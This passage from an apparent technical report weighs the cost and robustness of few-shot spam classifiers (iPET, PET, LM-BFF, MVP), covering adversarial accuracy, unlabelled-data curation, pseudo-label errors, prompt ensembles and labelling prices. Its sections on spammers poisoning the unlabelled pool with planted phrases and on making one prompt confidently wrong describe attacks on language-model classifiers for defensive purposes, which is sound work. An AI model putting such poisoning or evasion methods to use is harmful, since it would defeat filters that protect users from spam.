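Uesato and colleagues found a similar result with few labels. Training on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images gave 32.5 per cent accuracy under attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1 per cent, and adding the same images with labels raised it to 55.5 per cent. The unlabelled images thus gave about 94 per cent of the gain from labelled ones. They reported 97.6 per cent, apparently because they divided one score by the other instead of comparing the gains. With only 1,000 labels, the method reached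 47.7 per cent.

The last row of the table applies to iPET because iPET is ordinary self-training, which never alters a text during training or penalises a changed prediction. When Carmon and colleagues used ordinary self-training with the same half a million images, it provided no resistance. Nookala and colleagues write that their findings support the claims about images, but in the image experiments, unlabelled data improved resistance only when combined with adversarial training.

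That doesn't prove that iPET's 6.8-point gain over LM-BFF is spurious. The image attacks are aimed at the classifier under test, whereas AdvGLUE's are not. More varied text might well help against some of AdvGLUE's attacks because the classifier learns the task better. But this would be a different mechanism from the one in the theory, and it might fail against an attacker who studies the filter.

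A builder could add adversarial training to iPET. When Carmon and colleagues trained this way on images, they ran a ten-step search for an attack each time an image came up in training. The whole run took 28 hours on four graphics processors, or $224 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. More seriously, clean accuracy was almost 7 points lower than with ordinary self-training, which in a message filter would mean more mistakes on ordinary mail.

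### What curation involves

Nookala and colleagues took their unlabelled texts from standard research collections, which other people had already cleaned. The two 2019 image studies had to build their own pools, and they describe the work in detail. Both started from 80 Million Tiny Images, whose makers gathered 79 million pictures by typing keywords into search engines. Most of the pictures belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

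Carmon and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise relevant images, using the CIFAR-10 training set and a million pictures found with unrelated keywords. They removed anything that closely resembled a test image, which left 66 million candidates, and kept the 50,000 images per class that the classifier was most confident about. They estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of the images they kept were relevant, although many of those selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

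This selection also used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, as they acknowledge. Someone with only 128 labels couldn't train as good a selector, so experiments that reuse the pool with fewer labels don't count all the labels needed to create it.

Uesato and colleagues first filtered images by keyword, which left about 2 million. Half were dogs, while deer and frogs were scarce at about 50,000. The team then ranked the images in each class by a classifier's confidence and made three pools of different sizes. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the same network under the team's strongest attack.

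| Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (best earlier method) | 84.9 | 52.6 |
| 100,000 | 86.0 | 52.6 |
| 200,000 | 85.9 | 53.4 |
| 500,000 | 78.3 | 49.0 |

Adding the largest pool of unlabelled images gave worse results than adding none. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant images they included as they went further down the ranking. Some classes had also run out of suitable images, so the researchers duplicated some to keep the classes the same size. Carmon and colleagues did well with a pool of the same size, which suggests that size was not the problem, although the two groups also trained their networks differently.

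Carmon and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant data more directly by mixing random images into their pool. When about 80 per cent of the images were relevant, the result was close to that of the full pool, and at 50 per cent there was still a noticeable gain. With no relevant images, adversarial training gained almost nothing. A variant that trains on random noise instead of attacks did worse than it did without a pool when 20 per cent or fewer of the images were relevant. In their simplified model, a pool in which only a share α of the examples is relevant must be 1/α² times as large as a fully relevant pool to be as useful, so a half-relevant pool must be four times the size.

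The message filter has an advantage here, because its own traffic comes from exactly the right source. Uesato and colleagues show how much that can be worth: with 4,000 labels, 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10 itself gave 5.5 points more under attack than the same number from the web collection. Several jobs remain:

- **Duplicates.** A spammer may send one text to thousands of people, and a random sample can contain many copies. Copies of test messages are worse, because they make the filter look better than it is. In an early version of their work, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact copies of test images, and their scores came out 0.5 to 2 points too high.
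- **Private details.** Messages contain names, addresses and account numbers. A program can mask most of them, but masking every link and phone number also hides some of the best evidence of spam.
- **Permission.** The owner has to establish whether users have agreed to this use of their messages. For text from elsewhere, the question is whether the licence allows it.
- **Refreshing.** Spam changes, so a pool collected in January may contain little that resembles the attacks of June.

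Balancing the classes is hard when one class is rare. If 2 per cent of messages are spam, a random sample of 500 contains about 10 spam messages, too few to teach the classifier much. To find 250, the builder has to screen about 12,500 messages, and the obvious tool for that is the first-round classifier.

If that classifier is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of message, it correctly flags 225 spam messages and wrongly flags 1,225 ordinary ones. About 84 per cent of the messages added to the training set as spam are therefore ordinary mail. Even with 99 per cent accuracy, a third of the spam labels would be wrong. Taking only the most confident predictions should help, but it favours blatant spam over the disguised messages that the defence is meant to catch.

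### When the pseudo-labels are wrong

Uesato and colleagues replaced pseudo-labels at random to test how much damage wrong ones do. Adversarial accuracy hardly changed until more than 20 per cent were wrong. With half of them wrong, it had fallen by less than 10 points and was still 8 points above the best method without unlabelled data. Mistakes made by a real classifier did slightly more harm, but even when 48 per cent of its labels were wrong, the unlabelled images added 6.3 points.

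They explain this tolerance by the second term of the inequality. An image with the wrong label can still teach the classifier to keep its prediction steady when someone alters the image. Without adversarial training, there is no such benefit. In their experiments with ordinary training, clean accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each extra point of error in the labelling classifier. iPET uses ordinary training, so its builder should expect labelling errors to reduce accuracy in the same way.

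Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, are more concerned about wrong labels, even when the classifier learns from attacks. They trained image classifiers with 4,000 true labels and varied the size of the unlabelled pool and the accuracy of its pseudo-labels. Better pseudo-labels clearly raised both clean and adversarial accuracy, and poor ones did more harm as the pool grew.

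They also describe how self-training can entrench an error. A model confidently mislabels an example, the example enters the training set, and the next model learns to reproduce the mistake. The attacks most worth learning from are also the ones the classifier is most likely to mislabel. For example, a message filter might accept "fr3e pr1ze" because it has never seen those spellings. If the training set then includes enough such messages labelled "allow", the next model learns to treat odd spellings as a sign of ordinary mail.

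Zhang and colleagues propose training two networks together so that each can correct the other's mistakes. This works only while the networks differ, and in a simple version that the researchers tested, the two gradually became the same. iPET has a weaker form of this protection, since each of its models labels texts for the other and was trained on different labelled examples. But both models start from the same copy of ALBERT and use the same prompt, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

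### When attackers write part of the pool

If the unlabelled data comes from the service's own traffic, anyone who can send a message can add to it. A spammer might send harmless messages containing a phrase they plan to use in a later campaign. The filter marks the messages "allow", the builder trains on them with those labels, and the next version of the filter treats the phrase as a sign of ordinary mail.

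An attacker can poison a classifier through its unlabelled data, as Nicholas Carlini demonstrated in 2021 on image classifiers. The attacker adds a series of images that change gradually from a labelled example to the target image. The classifier then spreads the example's label from one image to the next until it reaches the target, so the attacker doesn't need to alter any labels. Unlabelled data are easy to poison because people rarely inspect them closely.

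The hard part of attacking the message filter is getting messages into the sample. If the builder draws 500 messages at random from one day's traffic, a spammer who wants to place five has to send about 10,000 that day. If the builder removes duplicates, the spammer also has to vary the wording. Rewriting 10,000 messages would cost only $150 at 1.5 cents each, the cost of the simpler attack that Sultana and colleagues tested, and using a program to swap a few words would cost almost nothing.

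The filter's owner can make poisoning harder by limiting how many messages any one sender contributes and by sampling over several weeks. It also helps to keep a human-labelled test set and compare each new version of the filter with the old one before deploying it. None of this is expensive, but the test set will reveal a poisoned phrase only if the phrase appears in it.

### Can a language model replace the curator?

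A large language model can label the pool or write the texts itself, and both are cheap at the assumed price of $2 per million input tokens. Labelling 500 messages of 100 tokens each costs 10 cents, not counting the instructions and the one-word answers. Labelling 500,000 costs $100, whereas a person who needs half a minute for each would take about 4,200 hours. The owner could train a small classifier on these labels, and so pay for the large model once per pool instead of for every message.

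A large model probably labels ordinary messages much better than a classifier trained on 128 examples, but it may not do better on disguised ones. In Sultana and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o missed rewritten spam about half the time. If a model with that weakness labels the pool, the small classifier will learn to accept the same disguises. And because spam is rare, a third of the messages labelled as spam will still be legitimate even if the labeller is right 99 per cent of the time.

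Generated texts need less curation. They contain no customer's private details, a spammer can't add messages to them directly, and the builder can ask for 250 messages of each class. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, generating 500 messages of 100 tokens each costs 50 cents.

A builder who uses generated texts gives up the match with real traffic. If those texts were as mild as many of Sultana and colleagues' rewritten messages, the filter would learn to recognise milder abuse than it will meet. Uesato and colleagues lost 5.5 points by taking images from the web, which is a reason for caution, although web images and generated texts may differ in different ways from the data they replace.

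Generated text also needs checking. If a builder asks for a new version of a known spam message, somebody has to confirm that the new version is still spam before reusing the original's label.

For this filter, generating text replaces the collection of real messages, which was already cheap because the service has plenty of them. Somebody still has to check the labels. Generated text looks more useful for a new service with no traffic, or for one that isn't allowed to train on its users' messages.

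### The bill for the message filter

Suppose the filter's owner uses a small fine-tuned classifier and runs iPET once a month with a new pool of 500 messages. Writing the programs to sample messages, remove duplicates and mask private details might take two days. Checking the masking on 200 messages at half a minute each takes an hour and 40 minutes a month.

Training takes little computation. Six runs of 250 steps, with eight messages per step, process 12,000 messages. If training on a message takes three times as much computation as classifying one, the runs take as much as classifying 36,000 messages, or about 52 minutes of the filter's normal work.

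The remaining work depends on how the owner balances the classes. If the owner accepts the messages the classifier picks as spam, the work takes about 20 hours a year after set-up. If a person reads all 1,450 flagged messages to remove the wrong ones, that adds 12 hours a month, for a total of about 165 hours a year, and the data is no longer unlabelled.

An owner who uses in-context learning with a commercial model can't save money this way, because putting the 500 pseudo-labelled messages into every input would add $100,000 a day at the assumed price without caching.

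Even for the fine-tuned filter, leaving a pool of 500 messages unlabelled saves little work. One person could label them all in a little over four hours, which would remove the wrong pseudo-labels and expose the cruder attempts at poisoning. The saving is substantial for a pool of 50,000, which would take more than 400 hours to label, while the programs that clean the messages would take no more work to write than for 500. But Nookala and colleagues never gave iPET more than 500 texts, so their results don't show whether a larger pool would make the filter any harder to fool.

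## What does it cost to combine several prompts?

Combining several prompts requires more computation but no extra text, labelled or unlabelled. Most of the extra computation recurs with every message, whereas iPET's happens only during training.

Nookala and colleagues tested the idea with PET. For film reviews they used four templates, each with "good" and "bad" as the answer words:

- "It was ____." before the review
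- "Just ____!" before the review
- "All in all, it was ____." after the review
- "In summary, the movie was ____." after the review

To classify a new review, the builder puts it into all four templates, runs each version through a separate fine-tuned copy of ALBERT and combines the four predictions.

### What grows with the number of prompts

Let M be the number of prompts, T the cost of training one model, S the daily cost of keeping one model loaded, and c the cost of one pass, which means running one model once on one message. A service with N messages a day then pays, over D days,

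$$M\,(T + D\,S + D\,N\,c)$$

Every term is proportional to M, but the terms differ greatly in size. Four training runs of 250 steps, with eight messages per step, process 8,000 messages. If, as before, training on a message takes three times as much computation as classifying it, the training equals 35 minutes of the message filter's normal work. Four copies of a 235-million-parameter model, at four bytes per parameter, fill about 3.8 gigabytes, and the graphics processor that Nookala and colleagues used has 48 gigabytes. The passes add the most computation, because the filter now makes four million a day instead of one million.

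LM-BFF, the method of Gao and colleagues, makes one pass for each set of demonstrations, rather than the single pass assumed in that comparison. With one demonstration per class, each as long as the message, a two-class input is three messages long. With two sets, LM-BFF processes six message lengths of text, more than PET does with four short templates. Nookala and colleagues don't report how many sets they used, but 64 examples per class allow 4,096 different pairs. PET needs more memory than LM-BFF because it keeps four models loaded, but it may well need less computation.

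Schick and Schütze (2020), who introduced PET in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, combined prompts for a different reason, which was to avoid relying on a bad one. With ten labelled examples, their worst prompt for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review scored 39.6 per cent and their best 52.4, and nobody can tell in advance which prompt is better from so few labels. The combined models scored 51.7 per cent without anyone having to choose a prompt. On news topics, the combination scored 87.0 per cent, two points above the best single prompt. All of these figures are for ordinary text, not adversarial text.

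### When a vote helps

Suppose each prompt misclassifies 20 per cent of attacked messages, and the filter takes the majority answer of three prompts. If the errors are independent, the filter is wrong only when at least two prompts are wrong at once:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The error rate falls from 20 per cent to about 10. Suppose instead that the prompts share half their errors. All of them misclassify the same ten of every hundred attacked messages, and each independently misclassifies one in nine of the other ninety. A single prompt is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but voting reduces the error rate by much less.

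| Prompts | Error with independent mistakes (%) | Error with half the mistakes in common (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 10.1 |

The last column stays at 10 per cent or above, however many prompts are combined. Going from three prompts to nine triples the computation and removes three errors per hundred messages.

Voting also needs prompts that are right more often than they are wrong. Dynamic Deceptor fooled GPT-4o 52 per cent of the time on spam text messages. If an attack fooled each of three prompts that often, the majority would be wrong 53 per cent of the time, even if the errors were independent.

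The original PET averages scores instead of counting votes, which avoids ties when the number of prompts is even and gives confident prompts more influence. For example, if the right class's score minus the wrong class's is 1, 1 and −5 for three prompts, a majority vote classifies the message correctly but the average doesn't. If the differences are −1, −1 and 5, the reverse is true. Averaging is therefore a poor choice against an attack that makes one prompt very confident in the wrong class.

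### Do prompts on the same model make the same mistakes?

PET's four models are likely to make many of the same errors, because they start from the same copy of ALBERT and split words into the same tokens. A misspelling such as "bybble" breaks into the same fragments whichever template surrounds it.

Attacks often transfer between different models. Roughly half of AdvGLUE's word-level candidates did, as did at least two thirds of Sultana and colleagues' successful rewrites. Two prompts on one model have much more in common than two models do, so attacks probably transfer between prompts even more often.

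Nookala and colleagues report only averages, not the number of AdvGLUE examples that fooled all four PET models, which would have measured this directly. A builder can measure it by collecting 100 attacked messages that fool the first prompt, running them through the other three, and counting how many fool those as well. If 80 of them fool every prompt, combining the prompts can correct at most 20. The test takes 300 passes, which cost 6 cents at the assumed price of $2 per million tokens.

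An attacker who can query the finished filter can keep editing a text until the combined answer changes, so a test of the defence should attack the combined prompts.

### How much of the gain comes from combining?

Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*. Their method, MVP, averages the scores from four templates, as PET does, but uses one fine-tuned model for all four. The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-large. The attack programs swapped words for near-synonyms or misspelled them, searching for edits that fooled the specific model being tested.

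Across three tasks and four attacks, MVP was on average 8 points more accurate under attack than standard fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary text. It also beat earlier defences based on adversarial training by 3.5 points.

These gains could have come from the prompting or the averaging, so the researchers varied the number of templates. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and AG News sorts news stories into four topics. The TextBugger attack used here only replaces words and doesn't add typos.

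| Templates | BoolQ, TextFooler | BoolQ, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard fine-tuning) | 28.2 | 38.3 | 42.9 | 61.8 |
| 1 | 35.9 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 67.3 |
| 2 | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.8 | 67.8 |
| 3 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 66.2 |
| 4 | 42.9 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 68.7 |

The first template accounts for 52 to 80 per cent of the total gain, depending on the column. The steady improvement that Raman and colleagues describe as they add templates appears on BoolQ but not on AG News. On AG News, three templates did worse than one, and going from one to four added only 2.8 points under TextFooler and 1.4 under TextBugger.

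Even the BoolQ figures overstate the gain from combining templates. The single template in the table, "I think ____", was the weakest of the four against TextFooler, scoring 35.9 per cent. The best scored 38.5, and the average was 37.2. Combining the four adds 7.0 points to the weakest template's score, but 5.7 to the average and only 4.4 to the best. For TextBugger on BoolQ, the paper's main results give 46.8 per cent for what seems to be the same four-template model, three points less than the table above. If the lower figure is right, the extra templates added about 2 points.

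The wording of a template probably doesn't matter much either. The meaningless template "Ruby emerald ____" scored 36.8 per cent, about as well as the sensible ones. Raman and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of prompting to the absence of a layer that standard fine-tuning adds to RoBERTa, with about 590,000 parameters that start at random values. Removing this layer does not add to the cost of classifying a message. When they removed it and kept only a small output layer, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.2 to 37.4 per cent on BoolQ, the same as with an average template. On AG News it rose from 42.9 to 46.7 per cent, somewhat less than with a template.

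Giving each class several answer words also improves accuracy, and it adds no passes. The model scores its whole vocabulary in a single pass, so it can check "true", "correct", "valid" and "accurate" in the same pass as "true" alone. With four templates, four words per class raised accuracy under TextFooler from 42.9 to 46.1 per cent on BoolQ and from 51.4 to 54.0 per cent on AG News. With one template, the gain on BoolQ was only 1.5 points.

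Some of the attacks in these experiments weren't valid. Raman and colleagues showed 250 BoolQ examples to annotators, who answered 85 per cent of the ordinary ones correctly but only 74 per cent of the attacked ones. So every method's true accuracy under attack is probably higher than the tables show.

A bigger problem for few-shot classifiers is that the template test used full training sets. In a separate test with less data, MVP trained on only 5 per cent of the AG News training set was as resistant as standard fine-tuning on all of it, but that is still about 6,000 labelled stories. With 64 labels per class, Nookala and colleagues found LM-BFF no better under attack than classic fine-tuning, to within half a point. Prompting may need more labels than that to help against attacks. Averaging could matter more when labels are few and the separate prompts are less reliable, but neither group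 tested this.

### Cheaper ways to combine

A builder can avoid part of PET's cost in several ways. The table compares them for four prompts.

| Method | Training runs | Models kept loaded | Passes per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, as tested in 2023 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One model for all templates (MVP) | 1, on four versions of each text | 1 | 4 |
| Small adapters on a common model | 4 small ones | 1, plus adapters | 4 |
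| Distilling into one model | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging the weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Further prompts only when unsure | 4 | 4 | 1.3, if 10 per cent are unsure |

**Distillation** means training one model to imitate several. PET included it from the start, although Nookala and colleagues left it out. Schick and Schütze train three models per prompt, because results vary between runs, and use all the models together to label a large set of unlabelled texts. They then train a single classifier on the newly labelled texts.

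The labels are probabilities rather than single classes, so the new classifier also learns where the group was unsure. Schick and Schütze divide the scores by 2 before converting them, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With scores of 5 and 2, for example, the probability of the higher-scoring class falls from 0.95 to 0.82.

On ordinary text, distillation lowers accuracy only slightly and sometimes raises it. In the original experiments, it improved results on all four tasks by 0.5 to 1.2 points. But in *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), a follow-up with ALBERT and 32 labelled examples per task, the undistilled group did better on average, by 1.4 points with one set of prompts and 2.1 with another.

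For the message filter, the saving in computation is large. Labelling 20,000 texts with four models takes 80,000 passes, and training the new classifier on them once takes as much computation as another 60,000 passes. The filter then runs three fewer passes on every message, which makes up for that computation in a little over an hour. But somebody has to collect and clean the 20,000 texts, which brings back the work described in the previous section and the risk that spammers wrote some of them.

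Distillation also may not preserve resistance to attack, for two reasons. First, the new classifier learns to agree with the group on the unlabelled texts, so if few of those are attacked messages, it may disagree with the group on attacked messages. Second, Schick and Schütze's final classifier is a standard one with a new output layer, the design that Raman and colleagues found easier to fool, though a builder could distil into a prompted model instead. Schick and Schütze don't test the distilled classifier under attack in either paper, and PET's 57.2 per cent on AdvGLUE comes from models without distillation.

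**Averaging the weights** merges the trained models into one by taking the mean of each parameter. It needs no unlabelled text, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. However, its predictions can differ from the average of the separate models' predictions. Suppose two networks each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. One has weights 1 and 1 and the other has −1 and −1, so both return the input unchanged. The averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the merged network always returns zero.

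Models fine-tuned briefly from one starting point seldom differ that much, but models trained with different templates may differ more than those trained with the same one. Raman and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which averaging the original and fine-tuned weights made a model more reliable on unfamiliar pictures, though they note that this work dealt with natural variation, not attacks.

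**Adapters** are small sets of added parameters, like those Liu and colleagues trained for T0. The builder trains one set per prompt and leaves the underlying model unchanged. If each set is 1 per cent of the model's size, four prompts need 4 per cent more memory instead of 300 per cent more. This saves a negligible amount for ALBERT, less than 3 gigabytes. For an 11-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, it saves about 65 gigabytes, roughly the memory of one large graphics processor. Adapters don't reduce the number of passes. The prompts would share even more errors, since nearly all their parameters are identical, although MVP gained several points on BoolQ with a single set of weights.

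**Using the other prompts only when the first gives a low-confidence answer** reduces the average number of passes per message to 1 + u(M − 1), where M is the number of prompts and u is the share of messages sent to the others. If u is 10 per cent, four prompts need 1.3 passes per message. This should lose little accuracy on ordinary traffic, since the first prompt's high-confidence answers are usually right.

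If a spammer makes the first prompt confidently wrong, the other three never run, and the filter is no stronger than a single prompt. Standard tests may miss this weakness because many attack programs stop as soon as the prediction changes. Confidence tends to be low at that point, so the other prompts still run, but a real attacker can keep going until it is high. An attacker can also send large numbers of borderline messages to trigger the extra prompts and raise the bill.

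The filter could instead run the other three prompts on all the messages the first one allows, since any spam it missed will be among them. But if 98 per cent of messages are ordinary mail, almost all messages would need the extra passes, so this would save almost nothing.

### Delay is not the same as computation

Four passes take four times the computation of one, but the filter can run them at the same time on separate processors because they don't depend on one another. The sender then waits only as long as the slowest pass takes.

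A filter that waits for every pass is as slow as the slowest one. If one pass in a hundred takes longer than a second, the chance that at least one of four does is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent. If the filter decides by majority vote, it can answer as soon as three prompts agree, so one slow pass is less likely to delay it.

A single processor can sometimes run several prompt templates without a proportional increase in time. Raman and colleagues timed the classification of 2,000 film reviews, sent one at a time. One template took 24.5 seconds in total and four took 35.7, or about 12 and 18 milliseconds per review. Four templates took only 1.45 times as long as one, probably because a graphics processor has spare capacity when it handles one short text at a time. The ratio would move towards four on a busy service whose processors are already fully used.

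The message filter receives about twelve messages a second on average, and one processor could classify 56 a second with four templates at the speed Raman and colleagues measured. At the earlier assumption of $2 per processor-hour, the owner pays $48 a day with either one template or four. The extra templates leave less room for busy periods, because they reduce the processor's capacity from about seven times the average traffic to about five.

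### Several prompts on a large language model

Combining prompts requires no training and no extra model storage, but an owner who uses a commercial model pays for every token, with no spare capacity to draw on. Using four prompts instead of one raises the message text from 100 million to 400 million tokens a day, and the bill from $200 to about $800 a day, or from $73,000 to $292,000 a year. These figures exclude the instructions in each prompt. With 50 tokens of instructions per prompt, one prompt costs $300 a day and four cost $1,200.

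Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SecPE*, report a far smaller overhead, 2.5 per cent in the paper's summary and 3.8 per cent in the main text. Their system combines prompts on encrypted messages using homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The user encrypts the message once with each prompt, the server runs the model on all the versions and adds up the scores, and the user decrypts the result.

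The percentages compare SecPE with encrypted classification by a single prompt, which is already extremely slow. Picking the highest score is hard under encryption because the server can't directly compare two encrypted numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that this step took longer than running the model, and they report cutting it from 2,060 seconds to 891. Without encryption, adding and comparing four scores takes almost no computation, and nearly all the added work comes from the extra passes through the model. An owner who doesn't encrypt messages should therefore expect four prompts to add about 300 per cent rather than 3.

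SecPE also adds little evidence that combining prompts resists attacks. Its classification tests used ALBERT, not a large language model, on the same six tasks and AdvGLUE. Of the 24 accuracy figures the paper gives for unencrypted models, 22 exactly match those of Nookala and colleagues. The other two, for PET on ordinary RTE and QNLI examples, match the 2023 figures for iPET. Rerunning the experiment would be unlikely to produce such a close match, so these figures appear to be copied from the earlier results. The paper does show that encryption barely changes accuracy, since PET's average under attack falls by only about half a point.

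The paper's image tests give some idea of what a very large number of prompts can achieve. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with captions, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Without encryption, accuracy was 66.4 per cent with one caption template, 67.6 with 80 and 68.6 with 247. Extra templates add almost no computation because CLIP processes the picture once, separately from the captions. In a text classifier, the message and the template share one input, so the model normally has to process the message again for each template.

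A service that runs a large model on its own hardware can avoid processing the message four times by placing it before the instructions. Most large language models process text from left to right, so the intermediate results for the message are the same whatever follows. The model can compute them once and reuse them for all four sets of instructions. With a 100-token message and 50 tokens of instructions per prompt, this reduces the total processed from 600 tokens to 300. The drawback is that all four prompts then share the same interpretation of the message, including any misinterpretation of a disguised word.

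Putting all four questions into a single request is cheaper still, but the model then has its first answer in context when it generates the second, and may repeat it. Prompts that set different tasks probably share fewer errors than prompts that only reword the question. For example, one prompt might have the model identify what the sender wants the reader to do, and another might have it correct the spelling before classifying the text.

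If four prompts gave a commercial model the same 5.9 points that separated PET from LM-BFF, and all of the filter's 20,000 daily spam messages were disguised, the filter would block 1,180 more of them a day. The extra $600 would come to about 51 cents per additional message blocked. If only a tenth of the spam were disguised, it would come to about $5 per message.

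## Do more labelled examples help, and is the method still few-shot?

Pseudo-labels and extra prompts both get more out of a small labelled set. The builder can also add more labelled examples. Nookala and colleagues tested this by training LM-BFF on SST-2 and matched MNLI with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 labelled examples per class. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over five runs, and the relative drops calculated from it, all in per cent.

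| K | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | Relative drop | MNLI, clean | MNLI, attacked | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6 | 56.5 | 39.0 | 69.1 | 49.1 | 28.9 |
| 32 | 93.2 | 55.3 | 40.7 | 75.2 | 49.9 | 33.6 |
| 64 | 94.0 | 54.1 | 42.4 | 76.7 | 47.1 | 38.6 |
| 128 | 94.2 | 58.8 | 37.6 | 80.8 | 51.7 | 36.0 |
| 256 | 94.7 | 63.1 | 33.4 | 83.2 | 53.6 | 35.6 |

They report that the relative drop "diminishes slightly" as K grows and that the two tasks agree, but this fits both tasks only from K = 64 upwards. On SST-2 the drop grows until K = 64 and then shrinks, while on MNLI it is larger with 256 examples per class than with 16.

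The MNLI classifier still gained from the extra labels. Its clean accuracy rose by 14.1 points and its adversarial accuracy by 4.5, so the gap between them widened.

With sixteen times as many labels, scores under attack were 6.6 points higher on SST-2 and 4.5 points higher on MNLI, but chance could account for a good part of these gains. On the 148 public SST-2 examples, 6.6 points is about ten answers. Scores also varied between training runs, especially at K = 16, and this variation alone gives the two gains standard errors of 2.6 and 2.2 points. The rise from K = 64 to K = 256 is larger (9.0 and 6.5 points), and scores varied less between runs at those two sizes. But the K = 64 score is the lowest in each column, and it may have been low by chance, which would exaggerate the rise.

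Some of the gain could also come from repeating each example less often, which gives the model less chance to learn accidental features and needs no extra labelling or compute. If LM-BFF always trained for 1,000 steps, it saw each SST-2 example 250 times at K = 16 and about 16 times at K = 256. Training it at K = 64 for only 250 steps would help separate this effect from the effect of having more labels.

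It is also doubtful that the gains continue as labels accumulate. Full fine-tuning on MNLI used about 393,000 labels and scored 51.8 per cent under attack, slightly less than LM-BFF with 768 labels. On SST-2 it scored 66.8 per cent, 3.7 points more than LM-BFF at K = 256. The comparison is rough, because full fine-tuning used no prompt and its scores probably come from the hidden part of AdvGLUE. Still, all these labels were for ordinary text, and there may be a limit to how much training on ordinary text can improve a classifier's accuracy on adversarial text.

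### What a label costs

Going from 16 to 256 examples per class takes 480 more labels on SST-2, which has two classes, and 720 more on MNLI, which has three. That works out to about 73 labels for each point of adversarial accuracy gained on SST-2 and 160 on MNLI. At half a minute per label, one person could do the extra SST-2 labelling in four hours.

Paying other people to label examples can cost more than the advertised price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers discarded unreliable crowdworkers' labels but still had to pay for them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate. People needed one to two hours per 100 examples, so the half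 a minute per example assumed for the message filter is only realistic for easy decisions.

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports prices for a task in which annotators mark what a review praises or criticises. The table lists these prices beside the pronoun figures.

| Task | Labeller | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Crowdworkers, all responses | $0.41 |
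| Pronouns | Crowdworkers, usable responses only | $0.93 |
| Pronouns | Students | $0.69 |
| Opinions in reviews | Three crowdworkers | £0.41 |
| Opinions in reviews | Self-hosted language model | $0.0025 at most |
| Opinions in reviews | GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive OpenAI model | About $0.36 |

The two model prices are based on about 10,000 tokens per example. A short message with short instructions needs far fewer, so labelling 500 messages in the earlier example cost only about 10 cents.

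At 93 cents each, the 480 extra labels would cost the message filter's owner about $450, or $68 per point if the SST-2 result carried over. Several opinions on each message would cost more. Ground Truth, a labelling service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, assigns three workers to each text by default. (It no longer accepts new customers, according to AWS's *Text labeling with Ground Truth*.)

Language models make large labelling jobs much cheaper. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates that labelling 42,000 lines of lyrics would cost A$87,500 with people and under A$75 with a model. The human figure looks too high. At the stated rates of 120 lines and A$25 an hour, it would pay for ten people to label every line, but the plan called for three per song. Three people per line would cost A$26,250, which is at least 350 times the model's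 cost.

According to the same analysis, setting up the model may take more time than it saves when there are fewer than about 1,000 lines. The filter's 512 labels are well below that, so assigning them by hand is simplest.

People and models can also share the labelling. *CrowdAgent* (2025) reports that a system for dividing the work between them cut the cost of one entailment dataset from $53.07 to $11.77 at the same target accuracy. Classifying many texts in one prompt makes the models' share cheaper. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) attributes the waste in its title to classifying texts one at a time.

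Cheap labels can be good enough for abuse detection, at least on ordinary posts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) studied German TikTok comments, where annotators had to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the human annotators. Classifiers trained on a large set of its labels did considerably better than those trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost.

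### Expert labels and rare cases

Some tasks need labellers with special knowledge. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives medical coding and legal triage as examples of work that still relies on classifiers trained on large expert-labelled datasets. If an expert charges $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each text, a label costs $5, and the 480 extra labels cost $2,400. Experts' limited availability may also be an obstacle. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* notes that it makes large-scale labelling hard to arrange.

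Labels can also take longer to collect when one class is rare. If 2 per cent of messages are spam, an annotator has to read about 12,800 random messages to find the 256 spam messages needed for K = 256. At half a minute each, that takes about 107 hours, compared with a little over four hours to label a ready-made balanced set of 512.

A set of 50 randomly chosen examples can include only one example of a class, or none. RAFT, a collection of 11 practical classification tasks, provides 50 labelled examples for each. In one task, the classifier decides whether a study belongs in a systematic review. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, found that 49 of that task's 50 examples had the same label. Another task sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, so at least 27 types have no example.

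### Labels that K leaves out

K counts only the examples used for training, but developers often use other labelled examples, called a development or validation set, to choose a prompt, set the learning rate or decide when to stop training.

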